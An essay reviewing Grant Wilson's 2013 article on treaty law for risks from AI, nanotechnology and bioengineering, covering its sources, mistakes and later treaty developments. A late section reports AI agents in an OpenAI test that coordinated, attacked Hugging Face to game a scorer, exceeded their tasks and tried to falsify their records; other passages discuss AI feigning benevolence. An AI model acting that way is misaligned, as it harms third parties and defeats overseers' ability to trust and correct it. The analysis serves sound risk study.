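# Grant Wilson's 2013 comparison of artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and bioengineering as risks for international law

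## The article and why it groups three technologies

In 2013 the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* published Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, a 58-page article on how a treaty might lower the odds that new technology causes a worldwide disaster. Wilson wants one binding treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). He uses "bioengineering" for any engineering of living organisms, from pest-resistant crops to viruses altered in a laboratory. Nanotechnology covers materials and devices between one and 100 nanometres in size (a human hair is about 100,000 nanometres wide), and he includes the molecular robots that some engineers expected to build in later decades. AI means intelligent computers in general, though most of the dangers he lists would come from superintelligent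 AI, which would be far more capable than humans.

The three technologies were at different stages when Wilson wrote. Two laboratories had already made bird flu viruses that spread easily between ferrets, but nobody had built a self-copying nanorobot or a superintelligent machine, or knew how to. Part of the reason he grouped them anyway predates the article.

### Wilson and the history of the paper

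Wilson came to the subject from environmental law. He was in the class of 2012 at Lewis & Clark Law School in Portland, Oregon. In an interview for *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, a web series by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), he told the institute's director, Seth Baum, that he had represented small island states at the 2010 climate conference in Cancún. Watching the talks stall while sea levels rose pushed him towards work on large-scale catastrophes. He had also followed the news about nanomaterials reaching the shops and about Craig Venter, the biologist whose team put a synthetic genome into a bacterium. He did not mention AI in this account of his interests, and his paper's discussion of it relies heavily on one research group, the Singularity Institute.

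Wilson found GCRI by searching Google for "global catastrophic risks", and in June 2012 he wrote to Baum for career advice. He had already written the paper by then, which fits the footnotes, where the last visits to web sources date from late January to 1 May 2012. The article therefore describes AI roughly as a well-read law student saw it that spring. Its examples include IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a Google car that had driven itself 140,000 miles and a robot that told jokes to live audiences. It was written before the image-recognition contest that autumn, which turned much of the field towards deep neural networks.

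GCRI announced the paper as its first accepted publication, and readers of the announcement found mistakes. One said Wilson was wrong to write that Peter Thiel, the former head of PayPal, had established the Singularity Institute and that the institute taught executives. Another pointed out that sarin, which Wilson had listed among biological weapons, is a chemical weapon. Wilson replied to the first reader that all versions were now correct and that the journal would check the facts before printing. The accepted manuscript on GCRI's website still contains the mistakes both readers identified.

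Since then Wilson has returned to environmental work. He runs Earth Law Center, which campaigns for ecosystems to have legal rights, and Lewis & Clark Law School describes him as an expert in that field and co-lead editor of a 2021 textbook on it. He discussed the book's second edition and topics such as animal law and ecocide on the podcast episode *Earth Law with Grant Wilson* (2026), from Aspen Leading Edge. He appears to have published nothing on AI since 2013. The nearest thing is a 2024 post on his organisation's website, *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, which Madeleine Debele wrote with the organisation's staff and which does not carry Wilson's name. It is about a state bill to deny legal personhood to lakes, animals and AI, and mentions only in passing the fear that AI threatens human existence.

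### What counts as a catastrophe

Wilson takes his central terms from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Because "serious" is vague, he adopts the editors' guideline that an event that killed 10 million people would qualify and one that killed 10,000 would not. The damage must reach several parts of the world, though not every country. The Spanish flu pandemic and both world wars qualify.

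An existential risk is a narrower category, covering threats of human extinction or of severe and permanent harm to the future quality of human life. The scheme goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserves the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential, so a future in which people survive but can never develop further would count as an existential disaster. It is much less clear whether that future would count under Wilson's definition, which refers to quality of life instead of potential.

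Wilson and Bostrom also differ over probability. Bostrom treated it as a separate dimension, so a risk can be existential whether it is likely or remote. Wilson includes low probability in his description of existential risk. This is hard to reconcile with his next paragraph, where he cites a magazine review of a book by the astronomer Martin Rees and reports that Rees believes there is a fifty per cent chance of human extinction before the twenty-second century. Wilson argues that remote disasters deserve costly rules because the stakes are enormous and the damage cannot be undone, but he would hardly need that argument if the odds were one in two.

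### Three premises and a ranking by time

Near the start of the article, Wilson gives three premises for a treaty. The first is that bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI pose global catastrophic or existential risks. The second is that existing international rules either leave them out or do too little about them. The third is that a convention built on the precautionary principle could reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty about a grave hazard permits or requires protective action.

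The claim about danger needs scientific evidence, and the claim about existing law needs a reading of the treaties. The claim that a new convention would work needs an explanation of why governments would obey it, which Baum thought was missing. In the interview, he told Wilson that states would have a great incentive to ignore the treaty and develop the technologies anyway. Wilson granted the difficulty. He thought massive public pressure could bring governments to sign, perhaps once a catastrophe loomed, and he argued that specific obligations and strong deterrents raise compliance. He cited the dispute settlement system of the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a good example and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as a weak one. This is helpful advice on drafting a treaty, but it explains less about why a country that was winning a technological race would join.

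Wilson distinguishes the three technologies by when they become dangerous. He argues that bioengineering already poses a global catastrophic or existential risk, and that nanotechnology and AI will pose one later, perhaps within a few decades. His evidence that bioengineering is already dangerous is mostly the bird flu experiments of 2011, a record of laboratory accidents and the falling price of made-to-order DNA. He writes that AI was nowhere near the level that would pose such a risk. He does not rank the technologies by severity or likelihood, so placing AI later does not necessarily mean he considers it less dangerous.

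Wilson's labels "immediate" and "future" for whole technologies are shorthand, because he is sorting scenarios by date. Heritable genetic changes to humans fall under bioengineering, yet he classes them as a future risk. Nanomaterials were already in more than 800 products, and he thinks they might cause a global catastrophe (though not extinction) if they spread everywhere and then proved highly toxic.

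The shorthand determines how much legal analysis each technology gets. Wilson goes through the treaties one by one only for bioengineering, because he considers it the only immediate danger and the only one of the three with much international law to examine. He calls nanotechnology and AI "essentially unregulated". That is an odd reason to leave them out, since a lawyer might be more interested in a technology that could cause extinction if no law covered it.

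Wilson devotes about eight pages of the manuscript to the science, benefits and risks of bioengineering, and about seven more to treaties. AI gets about three pages, slightly less than the failed lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Wilson argues in detail that existing law falls short on bioengineering, but he more or less asserts the same about AI.

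### Where the grouping came from

The grouping predates Wilson's article. In a famous piece for the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics and asked how they differed from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998 had alarmed him.

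Joy worried mainly about self-replication. A bomb does its damage once, whereas an engineered germ, a nanorobot or an intelligent robot could make more of itself. He also thought the new technologies would be far easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Knowledge alone would be enough to use them, so individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction. Companies were developing them for profit, which meant that inspectors would run into trade secrets. Joy concluded that humanity should give up the most dangerous lines of research, which he called relinquishment, and he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

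Two years later Bostrom included the same three in a longer list of ways humanity might go extinct, with a footnote on the controversy around Joy's essay. He tentatively ordered the list by how likely he thought each item was to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody switches off, and a genetically engineered pathogen came fifth. Wilson orders the risks by date and puts the pathogen first. Both lists could be right, since one is about likelihood and the other about timing, but reading Wilson's "now" and "later" as a measure of importance would give a ranking very different from Bostrom's.

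Bostrom also explained the problems that all such risks pose for institutions. Nobody can learn to manage extinction by trial and error. Safety from it benefits everyone, so markets will probably supply too little of it, and he would not accept national sovereignty as an excuse for inaction. Wilson also makes the trial-and-error point, as a reason for precaution, but they disagree about how far precaution should go. Bostrom warned that strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as those that shift the burden of proof, easily become simplistic, while Wilson wants a treaty that could shift that burden.

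The legal writing that Wilson draws on starts with *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a 2004 book by Richard Posner, who was then a US federal appeals judge. Wilson cites it on the laxer standards of laboratories in poorer countries and on how courts might handle difficult science. Baum said that Wilson's paper reminded him of the better parts of Posner's book.

The closest forerunner, however, is James Hughes's *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), which Wilson does not cite. Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that complete bans on technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses had never been politically feasible, and that nobody can prepare a defence against engineered plagues without studying plagues. He also argued that the same technologies might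 help to avert natural catastrophes. He therefore proposed global regulation of all three, with inspections and with sanctions for states that refused them.

Hughes even puts the three technologies in the same order as Wilson, treating bioweapons as a present threat, self-copying nanorobots as several decades off, and hostile machine minds as the most speculative. But he found slightly more law in force than Wilson later did, including WTO rules that apply to trade in nanomaterials. The only international rules he found for computing systems that might develop a will of their own were those on intellectual property.

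It is hard to tell how much of this literature Wilson knew. He cites neither Joy's essay nor Bostrom's 2002 paper, though he does cite a 2005 newspaper article in which Kurzweil and Joy attacked the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. These writers also share examples. Bostrom, Hughes and Wilson each describe the Australian researchers who accidentally made a mousepox virus with a 100 per cent death rate. Joy and Wilson both draw on a 1986 warning by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, about artificial bacteria that outcompete real ones. The evidence is weak, but it looks as though Wilson adopted an existing grouping of the three technologies.

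Wilson groups the three technologies for different reasons than Joy does. He argues that an accident in one country could harm all the others, dangerous work would move to wherever there were no rules, and states that regulated alone would fear falling behind. Self-replication matters in his discussion of nanotechnology but doesn't link all three, because the AI he worries about improves itself and does not need to copy itself. In this scenario, the "Singularity", people create a smarter-than-human intelligence that then designs a still smarter one, and so on.

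Wilson also groups the technologies because he expects the fields to merge. He gives the examples of a weapon in which a nanoparticle releases a lethal organism when it detects certain genes, and an advanced AI that invents new technologies using biology or nanotechnology. He argues that a single treaty would work better as the boundaries between the fields blur, and that states could extend it to undiscovered dangers.

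The geographical argument is sound, but it would apply equally well to nuclear weapons. Convergence is a good reason for shared oversight where the fields meet. However, grouping the technologies does not establish whether a rule written for a flu laboratory would be useful for a computer program.

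## Artificial intelligence: the risks listed and the sources behind them

Whether such a rule would help depends on what might go wrong with the program. Wilson covers this in about a page of the manuscript. He lists seven dangers without ranking them, and most concern a kind of machine that did not exist in 2012.

### AI in 2012 and the forecast for 2045

Wilson did not think the AI of 2012 was dangerous yet. His examples of its progress include Google's car, Watson, which he says analysed 200 million pages in three seconds, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He also includes cochlear implants, which help deaf people to hear and are hardly AI. Superhuman AI seemed a long way off to him, partly because a study had estimated that one human brain had as much processing power as all the world's general-use computers in 2007.

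He then reports Ray Kurzweil's much bolder forecast that engineers would reverse-engineer the human brain by the mid-2020s and computers would reach human-level intelligence by the end of that decade. Kurzweil expected the Singularity by 2045, with intelligence about a billion times that of everyone now alive combined. He had plotted how much computing power $1,000 buys and found that it doubled roughly every two years, a pattern that went back to 1900. He found similar growth in the number of internet hosts and nanotechnology patents.

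Wilson gives one sentence to the opposing view of the biologist Denis Bray, who argued that the human body's biochemical processes far surpass a robot's programmable mind. Both opinions come from the same 2011 feature in *Time* magazine, and Wilson does not try to decide between them.

A short Singularity Institute paper that Wilson cites for other purposes contains a better objection to Kurzweil's date. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight and that cheaper computing would not solve. If they were right, a curve of computing power per dollar cannot be used to predict when the Singularity will happen, and they declined to give a date themselves.

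They did think hardware might matter if the software came late. Many fast computers could then be ready to run it, and AI might become superintelligent before policy-makers had safety measures in place. This is worse for anyone drafting a treaty than a fixed date in 2045, because governments might get very little warning.

### Seven dangers of four kinds

The dangers on Wilson's list can be sorted into misuse, malfunction, conflicting goals and voluntary replacement.

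Wilson gives misuse the least attention. He fears that some individuals and companies will depart from the principles of "Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's name for AI whose benevolent motives stay stable as it improves itself. This concern would cover careless developers as well as malicious ones. His list omits terrorists' use of AI to attack computer networks or design a germ, which is odd because he gives bioterrorism its own subsection.

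Malfunction covers three of the dangers:

- AI may suffer a "mechanical failure", which means that it does not work as its makers designed it.
- A system that can alter its own program may be very hard to predict or control. (This fits the heading loosely, since such a system might be working exactly as its goal requires.)
- Errors, collapses or viruses may disrupt an AI that manages nuclear weapons or transport. No superintelligence is necessary here, because a mediocre program with authority over missiles could do enough damage.

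On the risk of conflicting goals, Wilson suggests that a programming error could give AI the goal of destroying humanity, or that well-meant goals could clash with human interests. If the AI were also more intelligent than people, it might be able to wipe them out. He adds that evolutionary pressure and self-preservation may drive AI to compete with humans for scarce resources.

The last danger is that people will choose to transfer themselves from their biological bodies to machines. Wilson calls this "calculated self-termination" and takes it from John Leslie's book *The End of the World*. No machine harms anybody in this scenario, and whether it is a catastrophe is debatable. It would probably count as extinction on Wilson's definition, but perhaps not on Bostrom's, since intelligent life from Earth would continue.

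### A risk with an "enormously low" chance

Wilson opens the list by claiming that AI poses a global catastrophic or existential risk even if the chance of disaster is "enormously low". This is true only because he defines these risks by the damage they could do. Any disaster that was big enough and not strictly impossible would qualify, including an invasion from space, so meeting his definitions is not enough to justify a treaty on AI.

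To decide whether a treaty is worth its expense, a government would need at least a rough idea of the odds. About seven billion people were alive in 2012, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean 7,000 deaths on average, while a one-in-a-trillion chance would mean less than a hundredth of one death. Most people would call both chances extremely low, but only the first might justify an expensive treaty. Counting future generations would raise both figures, but the first would still be a million times larger. After a page of possibilities, Wilson concludes that the risk from AI is "clear", but he doesn't estimate its probability.

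Wilson's sources had a stronger argument, because real uncertainty about a huge danger gives governments a much better reason to act than a negligible chance does. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that researchers had badly underestimated the difficulty of AI in the past, but that this did not prove they would always fail. They argued that nobody could confidently predict human-level AI within a few decades or rule it out, so safety plans should allow for it. Yudkowsky (2008) went further in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for the Bostrom and Ćirković collection. He thought sudden, large jumps in machine intelligence were likely, though he admitted that he could not calculate the probability.

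### The footnotes

The AI pages of the manuscript have 34 footnotes, numbered 133 to 166, and 13 of them cite Singularity Institute material. The share is higher in the subsection on risks, where six of 13 footnotes do so. All the notes citing Institute material draw on only six documents: two introductory web pages, a web version of the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky's chapter, a conference paper by Kaj Sotala, and an interview with an advocate of the Institute.

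His other sources vary in quality. Wilson relies on the *Time* feature four times. He cites the interview for the view that humans need AI for their long-term survival, and the Singularity Action Group's website for the idea that AI could run society without human bias. His source for the study of the brain's processing power is a CNN story about the robot comedian. He cites *Illusafact*, a 2011 book by Robert Schram, for the claims that AI could exterminate or outcompete humanity. He also cites more scholarly works, including *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. But he uses the journal *AI Magazine* only for a definition and for AI's practical uses, so his readers do not learn what most AI researchers thought of the dangers.

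Wilson's reliance on the Institute was understandable, since it had thought about this subject at length, but it existed to reduce the risk it described. He distrusts physicists who judge the safety of their own experiments, and some of that caution would have been useful here. More seriously, he leaves out or changes some of the Institute's most important arguments.

### Failure, malice and control

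Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure from philosophical failure, but noted that a project could suffer from both. In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its makers think, because they have misunderstood their own code. In a philosophical failure, the makers have tried to build the wrong thing, so even success would help nobody. Wilson cites the chapter for "mechanical failure", a term that suggests a broken part, and describes only technical failure.

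Yudkowsky's main example is a machine that goes wrong without malfunctioning. Bill Hibbard had proposed building machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then pursue human happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a real smile. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by doing what people wanted, so it would seem safe. Once superintelligent, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard disputed the reasoning, and he later revised his design so that people's agreement would shape what the machine recognised as happiness. Even so, the example shows that good behaviour during testing may not last, because the machine's circumstances change when it becomes more powerful than its makers.

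As an example of philosophical failure, Yudkowsky imagined somebody programming an AI to bring about communism, or any other favourite political system, in the belief that it would make people happy. The AI would keep pursuing that system even if the evidence later showed that it made people miserable. Wilson comes close to this idea when he mentions benevolent goals that conflict with human interests. The distinction matters for regulation because an inspector can at least try to check whether a system does what its designers intended, but a system whose designers intended the wrong thing would pass the same check.

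Wilson also treats Friendly AI as a set of principles that developers might disobey. Yudkowsky saw it as a field of knowledge that still had to be created, and he thought it quite possible that nobody would solve the problem in time. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected the solution to involve an AI that learned human values by observing and questioning people, because those values were too complicated to write down as a fixed list. No company, however conscientious, could have complied with Friendly AI principles in 2012, so a treaty could have funded the research but not enforced its results.

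More strangely, Wilson's conclusion warns of a machine "programmed to act maliciously", although Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction in a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice". They argued that a superintelligent AI might, without any ill will, use up scarce resources that humans need to survive. For example, it could take all the available energy for some unrelated goal. Wilson's phrase is defensible, because a human programmer could be malicious even if machines do not become so by themselves. But his list of risks doesn't include a malicious programmer, only a programming error and developers who neglect Friendly AI.

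Wilson includes competition for resources, but he attributes it to evolution and self-preservation, citing Schram. Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned evolution only as one example of how an AI might come to have such a goal. They also warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop. Wilson omits this warning, although such deception would be a serious problem for any inspection system.

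He is more faithful to Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, at least on control. Sotala's main worry was indeed that people would find a greater-than-human intelligence hard to anticipate and control. The paper gives several reasons that Wilson leaves out:

- An AI on powerful hardware could think much faster than a person.
- It might rewrite its own reasoning to remove the biases that people suffer from.
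- It could copy itself, and the copies could constantly exchange information.
- People would misjudge it, because they instinctively treat other minds as human.

Sotala wrote that self-improvement might or might not set off a chain reaction. He argued that seemingly benign goals could soon come into conflict with human interests, and that an AI would not have to be hostile to be a threat. That argument supports half of the sentence for which Wilson cites the paper, but the other half, about a programming error that orders AI to destroy humanity, has no basis in Sotala's text.

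### Three obstacles to regulating AI

Wilson thought there was almost no international law on AI, so he had no treaties to analyse. He also mentions in passing that the benefits and dangers of AI are hard to separate. The superintelligence that might destroy humanity might also cure every disease and produce extraordinary amounts of food. He compares this with the dispute over Iran's nuclear technology, which Iran said was for energy but most other countries believed was for weapons.

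The comparison works for misuse, which depends on what a government secretly intends. It works badly for the other dangers, because a developer with entirely peaceful aims could still build an AI whose goals conflicted with everyone's interests. Yudkowsky had also explained why AI differs from nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, and isotope centrifuges are large and visible. The raw materials for AI were already in watches, phones and dishwashers, and only the knowledge of how to build it was missing.

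The second difficulty, Wilson argues, is that countries may compete for speed at the expense of safeguards if there is no global treaty. He gives this as a reason to adopt one. In a footnote, he quotes the Singularity Institute's warning that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety might win an AI arms race.

Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Institute had also reached a less convenient conclusion, that the benefits of AI, together with the competitive advantages, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". They were responding to proposals such as Joy's, and their main alternative was research on Friendly AI. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its web version of the text, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has the slightly stronger "very difficult to enforce".

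Wilson very probably saw this doubt about treaties. He visited the Institute's summary page in March 2012 and quoted a line from it about eradicating diseases and averting nuclear risks. His quotation follows the wording of the 2010 paper almost exactly, and the doubt appears in the next sentence of that paper. He could have replied that the same paper recommended research into international cooperation on AI, and that a treaty which regulated AI without banning it would be easier to enforce. But he never mentions that his main source on AI doubted the kind of remedy he was proposing.

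Yudkowsky's chapter raises an even harder problem for a treaty, which is that compliance by most developers would not be enough if a single unsafe AI could cause a global catastrophe. He thought laws could help if most developers were willing to build safe AI and the few exceptions could do only limited damage. In that case, governments might require researchers to publish their safety strategies, for example, or penalise those whose AI caused harm. Wilson wants every state to join because dangerous work could move to unregulated countries, but he does not consider what happens if one laboratory in a member state breaks the rules.

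### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about the list. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had begun to communicate with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and tried to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done.

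The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the data, and these were often unreliable, so some of the exact figures may be wrong. Their report is still far better evidence than anything available to Wilson in 2012.

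The closest match on Wilson's list is a mistaken goal that conflicts with human interests. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued the score in a way that harmed another company. The incident was closer to a technical failure in Yudkowsky's sense than to a "mechanical failure", because the agents were very good at what they were trying to do. It was also not misuse, because OpenAI had asked for hacking inside a test and nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for clues about a scorer, so their apparent motive fits indifference much better than malice.

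The incident also resembles two warnings that Wilson left out. Sotala had suggested that a dangerous AI might be better compared to a society of perfectly coordinated agents than to a lone genius. OpenAI's agents were far from perfectly coordinated, but Wijk and colleagues found that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. The falsified records partly resemble the behavior described in the 2010 warning about AI that only pretends to be safe, though the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not waiting for a chance to seize power.

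The fear that people will struggle to predict and control AI also has some support. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. Axios called the attack a "warning shot" and reported researchers' view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

Much of the list remains untested. The agents were not superintelligent and, Wijk and colleagues found, had misunderstood how the scorer checked their work. The incident therefore cannot show whether an intelligence explosion is possible or whether superior machines would take the resources people need. It did not involve an AI in charge of nuclear weapons or transport, or people who wanted to become machines. The harm was far below the 10 million deaths in Wilson's guideline for a global catastrophe. But Wilson expected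 conflicts between human and machine goals to become dangerous once AI was cleverer than people, and these agents attacked a real company well before that point.

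## Bioengineering and nanotechnology: the risks and the reach of existing treaties

Wilson had much firmer evidence for the dangers of bioengineering than for those of AI. The viruses that worried him already existed, and pathogens had escaped before from laboratories like the ones that held them. The evidence for nanotechnology's dangers fell in between, because some of the technology was already on sale and some was being tested in laboratories, but the most advanced kinds existed only in computer models.

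### The bird flu experiments

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, announced that his laboratory had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. A laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had also made a version that spread easily.

Natural H5N1 rarely passes from person to person. Wilson reports that it had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but only 346 people in all. He points out that the percentage is too high, because many infections go unreported. Yet he repeats a magazine's estimate that an equally deadly seasonal flu would kill 20 million Americans a year. At a 60 per cent death rate, 20 million deaths would require about 33 million infections, which is plausible for one flu season, so the estimate seems to be based on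 the same inflated percentage.

Even if the death rate were 2 per cent, the virus would kill about 15 million people worldwide if it infected the same share of people everywhere, which is above Wilson's guideline of 10 million for a global catastrophe. The altered virus's lethality in people is uncertain. Fouchier's team reported in *Science* in June 2012 that none of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died.

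Before the papers came out, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* leave out some details, because a government or a terrorist group might use them to make a weapon. Some critics thought nobody should have made the viruses at all, since they might escape or be stolen. Defenders replied that H5N1 could mutate in the same way in nature, and that studying the changes first would help people prepare.

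The board had no power to stop publication. Wilson's article ends its account of the dispute with the data still unpublished. In *Emerging Technologies*, a shorter essay for general readers, Wilson (2012) added that the journals had complied and that the studies were later published with the board's support.

### Accidents, attacks and altered humans

Wilson calls the risk of an accident immediate because dangerous engineered viruses already exist and laboratories have a poor safety record. In 1978, a smallpox leak killed a woman who worked one floor above the laboratory. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, and in 2007 foot-and-mouth disease probably got out of a British site through a leaky pipe. The Associated Press found more than 100 accidents and lost shipments in the United States between 2003 and 2007. Neither bird flu laboratory worked at the highest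 safety level, although non-binding guidelines recommended it.

Wilson is probably mistaken when he writes that many scientists blame a Chinese laboratory for the swine flu outbreak of the late 2000s. That suspicion mostly concerns an earlier H1N1 flu, which reappeared in 1977 after two decades. The other accidents he cites are real, but they were small and did not involve engineered organisms. They show that germs escape, but Wilson has to infer what would happen if a much worse one did. He quotes the chemist Richard Ebright's prediction that the new H5N1 would "inevitably escape, and within a decade", but fifteen years later no such escape is publicly known.

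Wilson's evidence on bioterrorism is weaker. He describes a salmonella attack on salads, apparently meant to swing a local election, and the Tokyo subway attack, which used a chemical. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, add the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, and the Soviet Union's work on antibiotic-resistant anthrax. On this record, governments have come much closer than terrorists to engineering a catastrophic germ. Wilson fears that cheaper equipment and published research will narrow the gap.

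The third risk is heritable genetic change in humans, which Wilson places in the future. Altered people might regard everyone else as inferior and fit for slavery, or unaltered people might attack them first. The first step came only five years after his paper, in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Two edited children are still very far from a war between human species, and Wilson gives little reason to expect one.

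Wilson and Baum treat the benefits more carefully in their joint paper. They argue that bioengineering is "dual-use", meaning that the same advance can help or harm, and that it can lower some global catastrophic risks while raising others. The bird flu work might lead to a vaccine, for example, and engineered algae might turn carbon dioxide into fuel. They define a risk's size as its probability times its harm, so a regulator would need to know whether an experiment prevents more expected deaths than it causes. They do not attempt this calculation for H5N1. It would be very hard, because the chance of an escape and the chance that the research stops a natural pandemic are both guesses.

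### One virus under three treaties

Suppose Fouchier's virus is stored in a freezer in the Netherlands, a party to all three global treaties that Wilson examines.

The Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) requires governments to "regulate, manage or control" the risks from using or releasing living modified organisms. Wilson argues that keeping a virus in a laboratory counts as using it, even though it is not a release. On this reading, the Dutch government would have to address the risk, but the convention does not specify a safety level, training or inspections, and it has no means of enforcing the duty.

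Wilson may overstate the convention's reach. The duty concerns organisms that are "likely to have adverse environmental impacts", and a virus that will probably never leave its freezer may not qualify. He raises a similar objection to a later agreement on liability, whose duty to prevent damage depends on a "significant likelihood" that it will happen, but he does not apply it to the convention.

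The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000) expands on the Convention on Biological Diversity and expressly covers viruses. Wilson reads it as mainly a trade treaty, whose rules mostly apply to organisms that cross a border. If an engineered virus escaped in the Netherlands and threatened Germany, the Dutch government would have to notify Germany, but this would do little to prevent a pandemic. Governments must also assess and manage risks, but each decides for itself which risks are acceptable. This is a poor arrangement for a contagious virus, because one lenient government can endanger everyone. It may be tolerable for genetically modified maize, which the United States welcomes and much of Europe resists.

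Part of Wilson's reading depends on misquoting Article 4, which he says covers "transboundary development, handling, transport" and several other activities. He argues that "transboundary" limits the whole list. Article 4 refers instead to "transboundary movement, transit, handling and use". The longer list comes from Article 2, which is not limited to transboundary activities and obliges governments to ensure that work with modified organisms prevents or reduces the risks. The protocol therefore probably does cover the Dutch freezer, but the Article 2 duty is nearly as vague as the one in the convention.

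The liability agreement had only two members when Wilson wrote. It came into force in 2018, but it deals mostly with damage that has already happened.

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Fouchier's purpose was to prepare for a pandemic, so his virus is exempt. The convention's members have called for safer laboratories, but only in non-binding statements. A government that kept the same virus as a weapon would be violating the convention, but there are no international inspectors to detect it.

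Even less international law applies to the Wisconsin virus, because the United States has not joined the biodiversity convention or the Cartagena Protocol. In his 2012 essay, Wilson wrongly says that the United States did not ratify the Biological Weapons Convention either. It ratified that convention in 1975 and is still a party. Wilson's 2013 article lists the United States as absent only from the other two treaties. Hughes makes a related mistake when he writes that the Bush administration withdrew from the weapons convention in 2001. The administration withdrew from negotiations on a protocol that would have added inspections.

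Hughes mentions a rule that Wilson overlooks, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires all states to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It binds even countries that have not joined the treaties, so international law covered bioterrorism better than Wilson suggests. The resolution was not designed to prevent accidents in legitimate research.

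The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine bans heritable changes to humans outright, but Wilson counts only 29 participants among the Council's 47 members and none elsewhere. He rejects Francis Fukuyama's suggestion that creating a new human species could be a crime against humanity, because that crime requires an attack on civilians and a scientist who wants to improve a child is not attacking anyone. China was outside the European convention when He Jiankui edited human embryos, but a Chinese court still sent him to prison for three years. National law can therefore punish such work without a treaty, at least where the government wants to.

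### Biological rules in 2025 and 2026

Wilson's complaint that the Biological Weapons Convention had only 165 parties is now mostly out of date. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, gives the current number as 189 but notes that the convention still lacks an independent inspection body.

Governments spent seven years negotiating an inspection protocol before the United States pulled out in 2001. The Bush administration thought the protocol would be ineffective, harm biodefence research and burden industry. The Obama administration also opposed it, arguing that cheats could easily pass off their work as legitimate. Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks in Geneva, reports in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) that some delegates wanted to continue without the Americans. They could not, because every decision needed consensus.

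A new working group has been trying to strengthen the convention since its last review conference, in 2022. In December 2025 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told delegates that the convention needed a "credible verification mechanism". She warned that failure to agree on a report could delay progress until 2028 (CBW Events, 2025). The delegates agreed on about half of the draft but not on a full report. At the annual meeting that followed, governments could not adopt a programme of work, according to the official report from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025).

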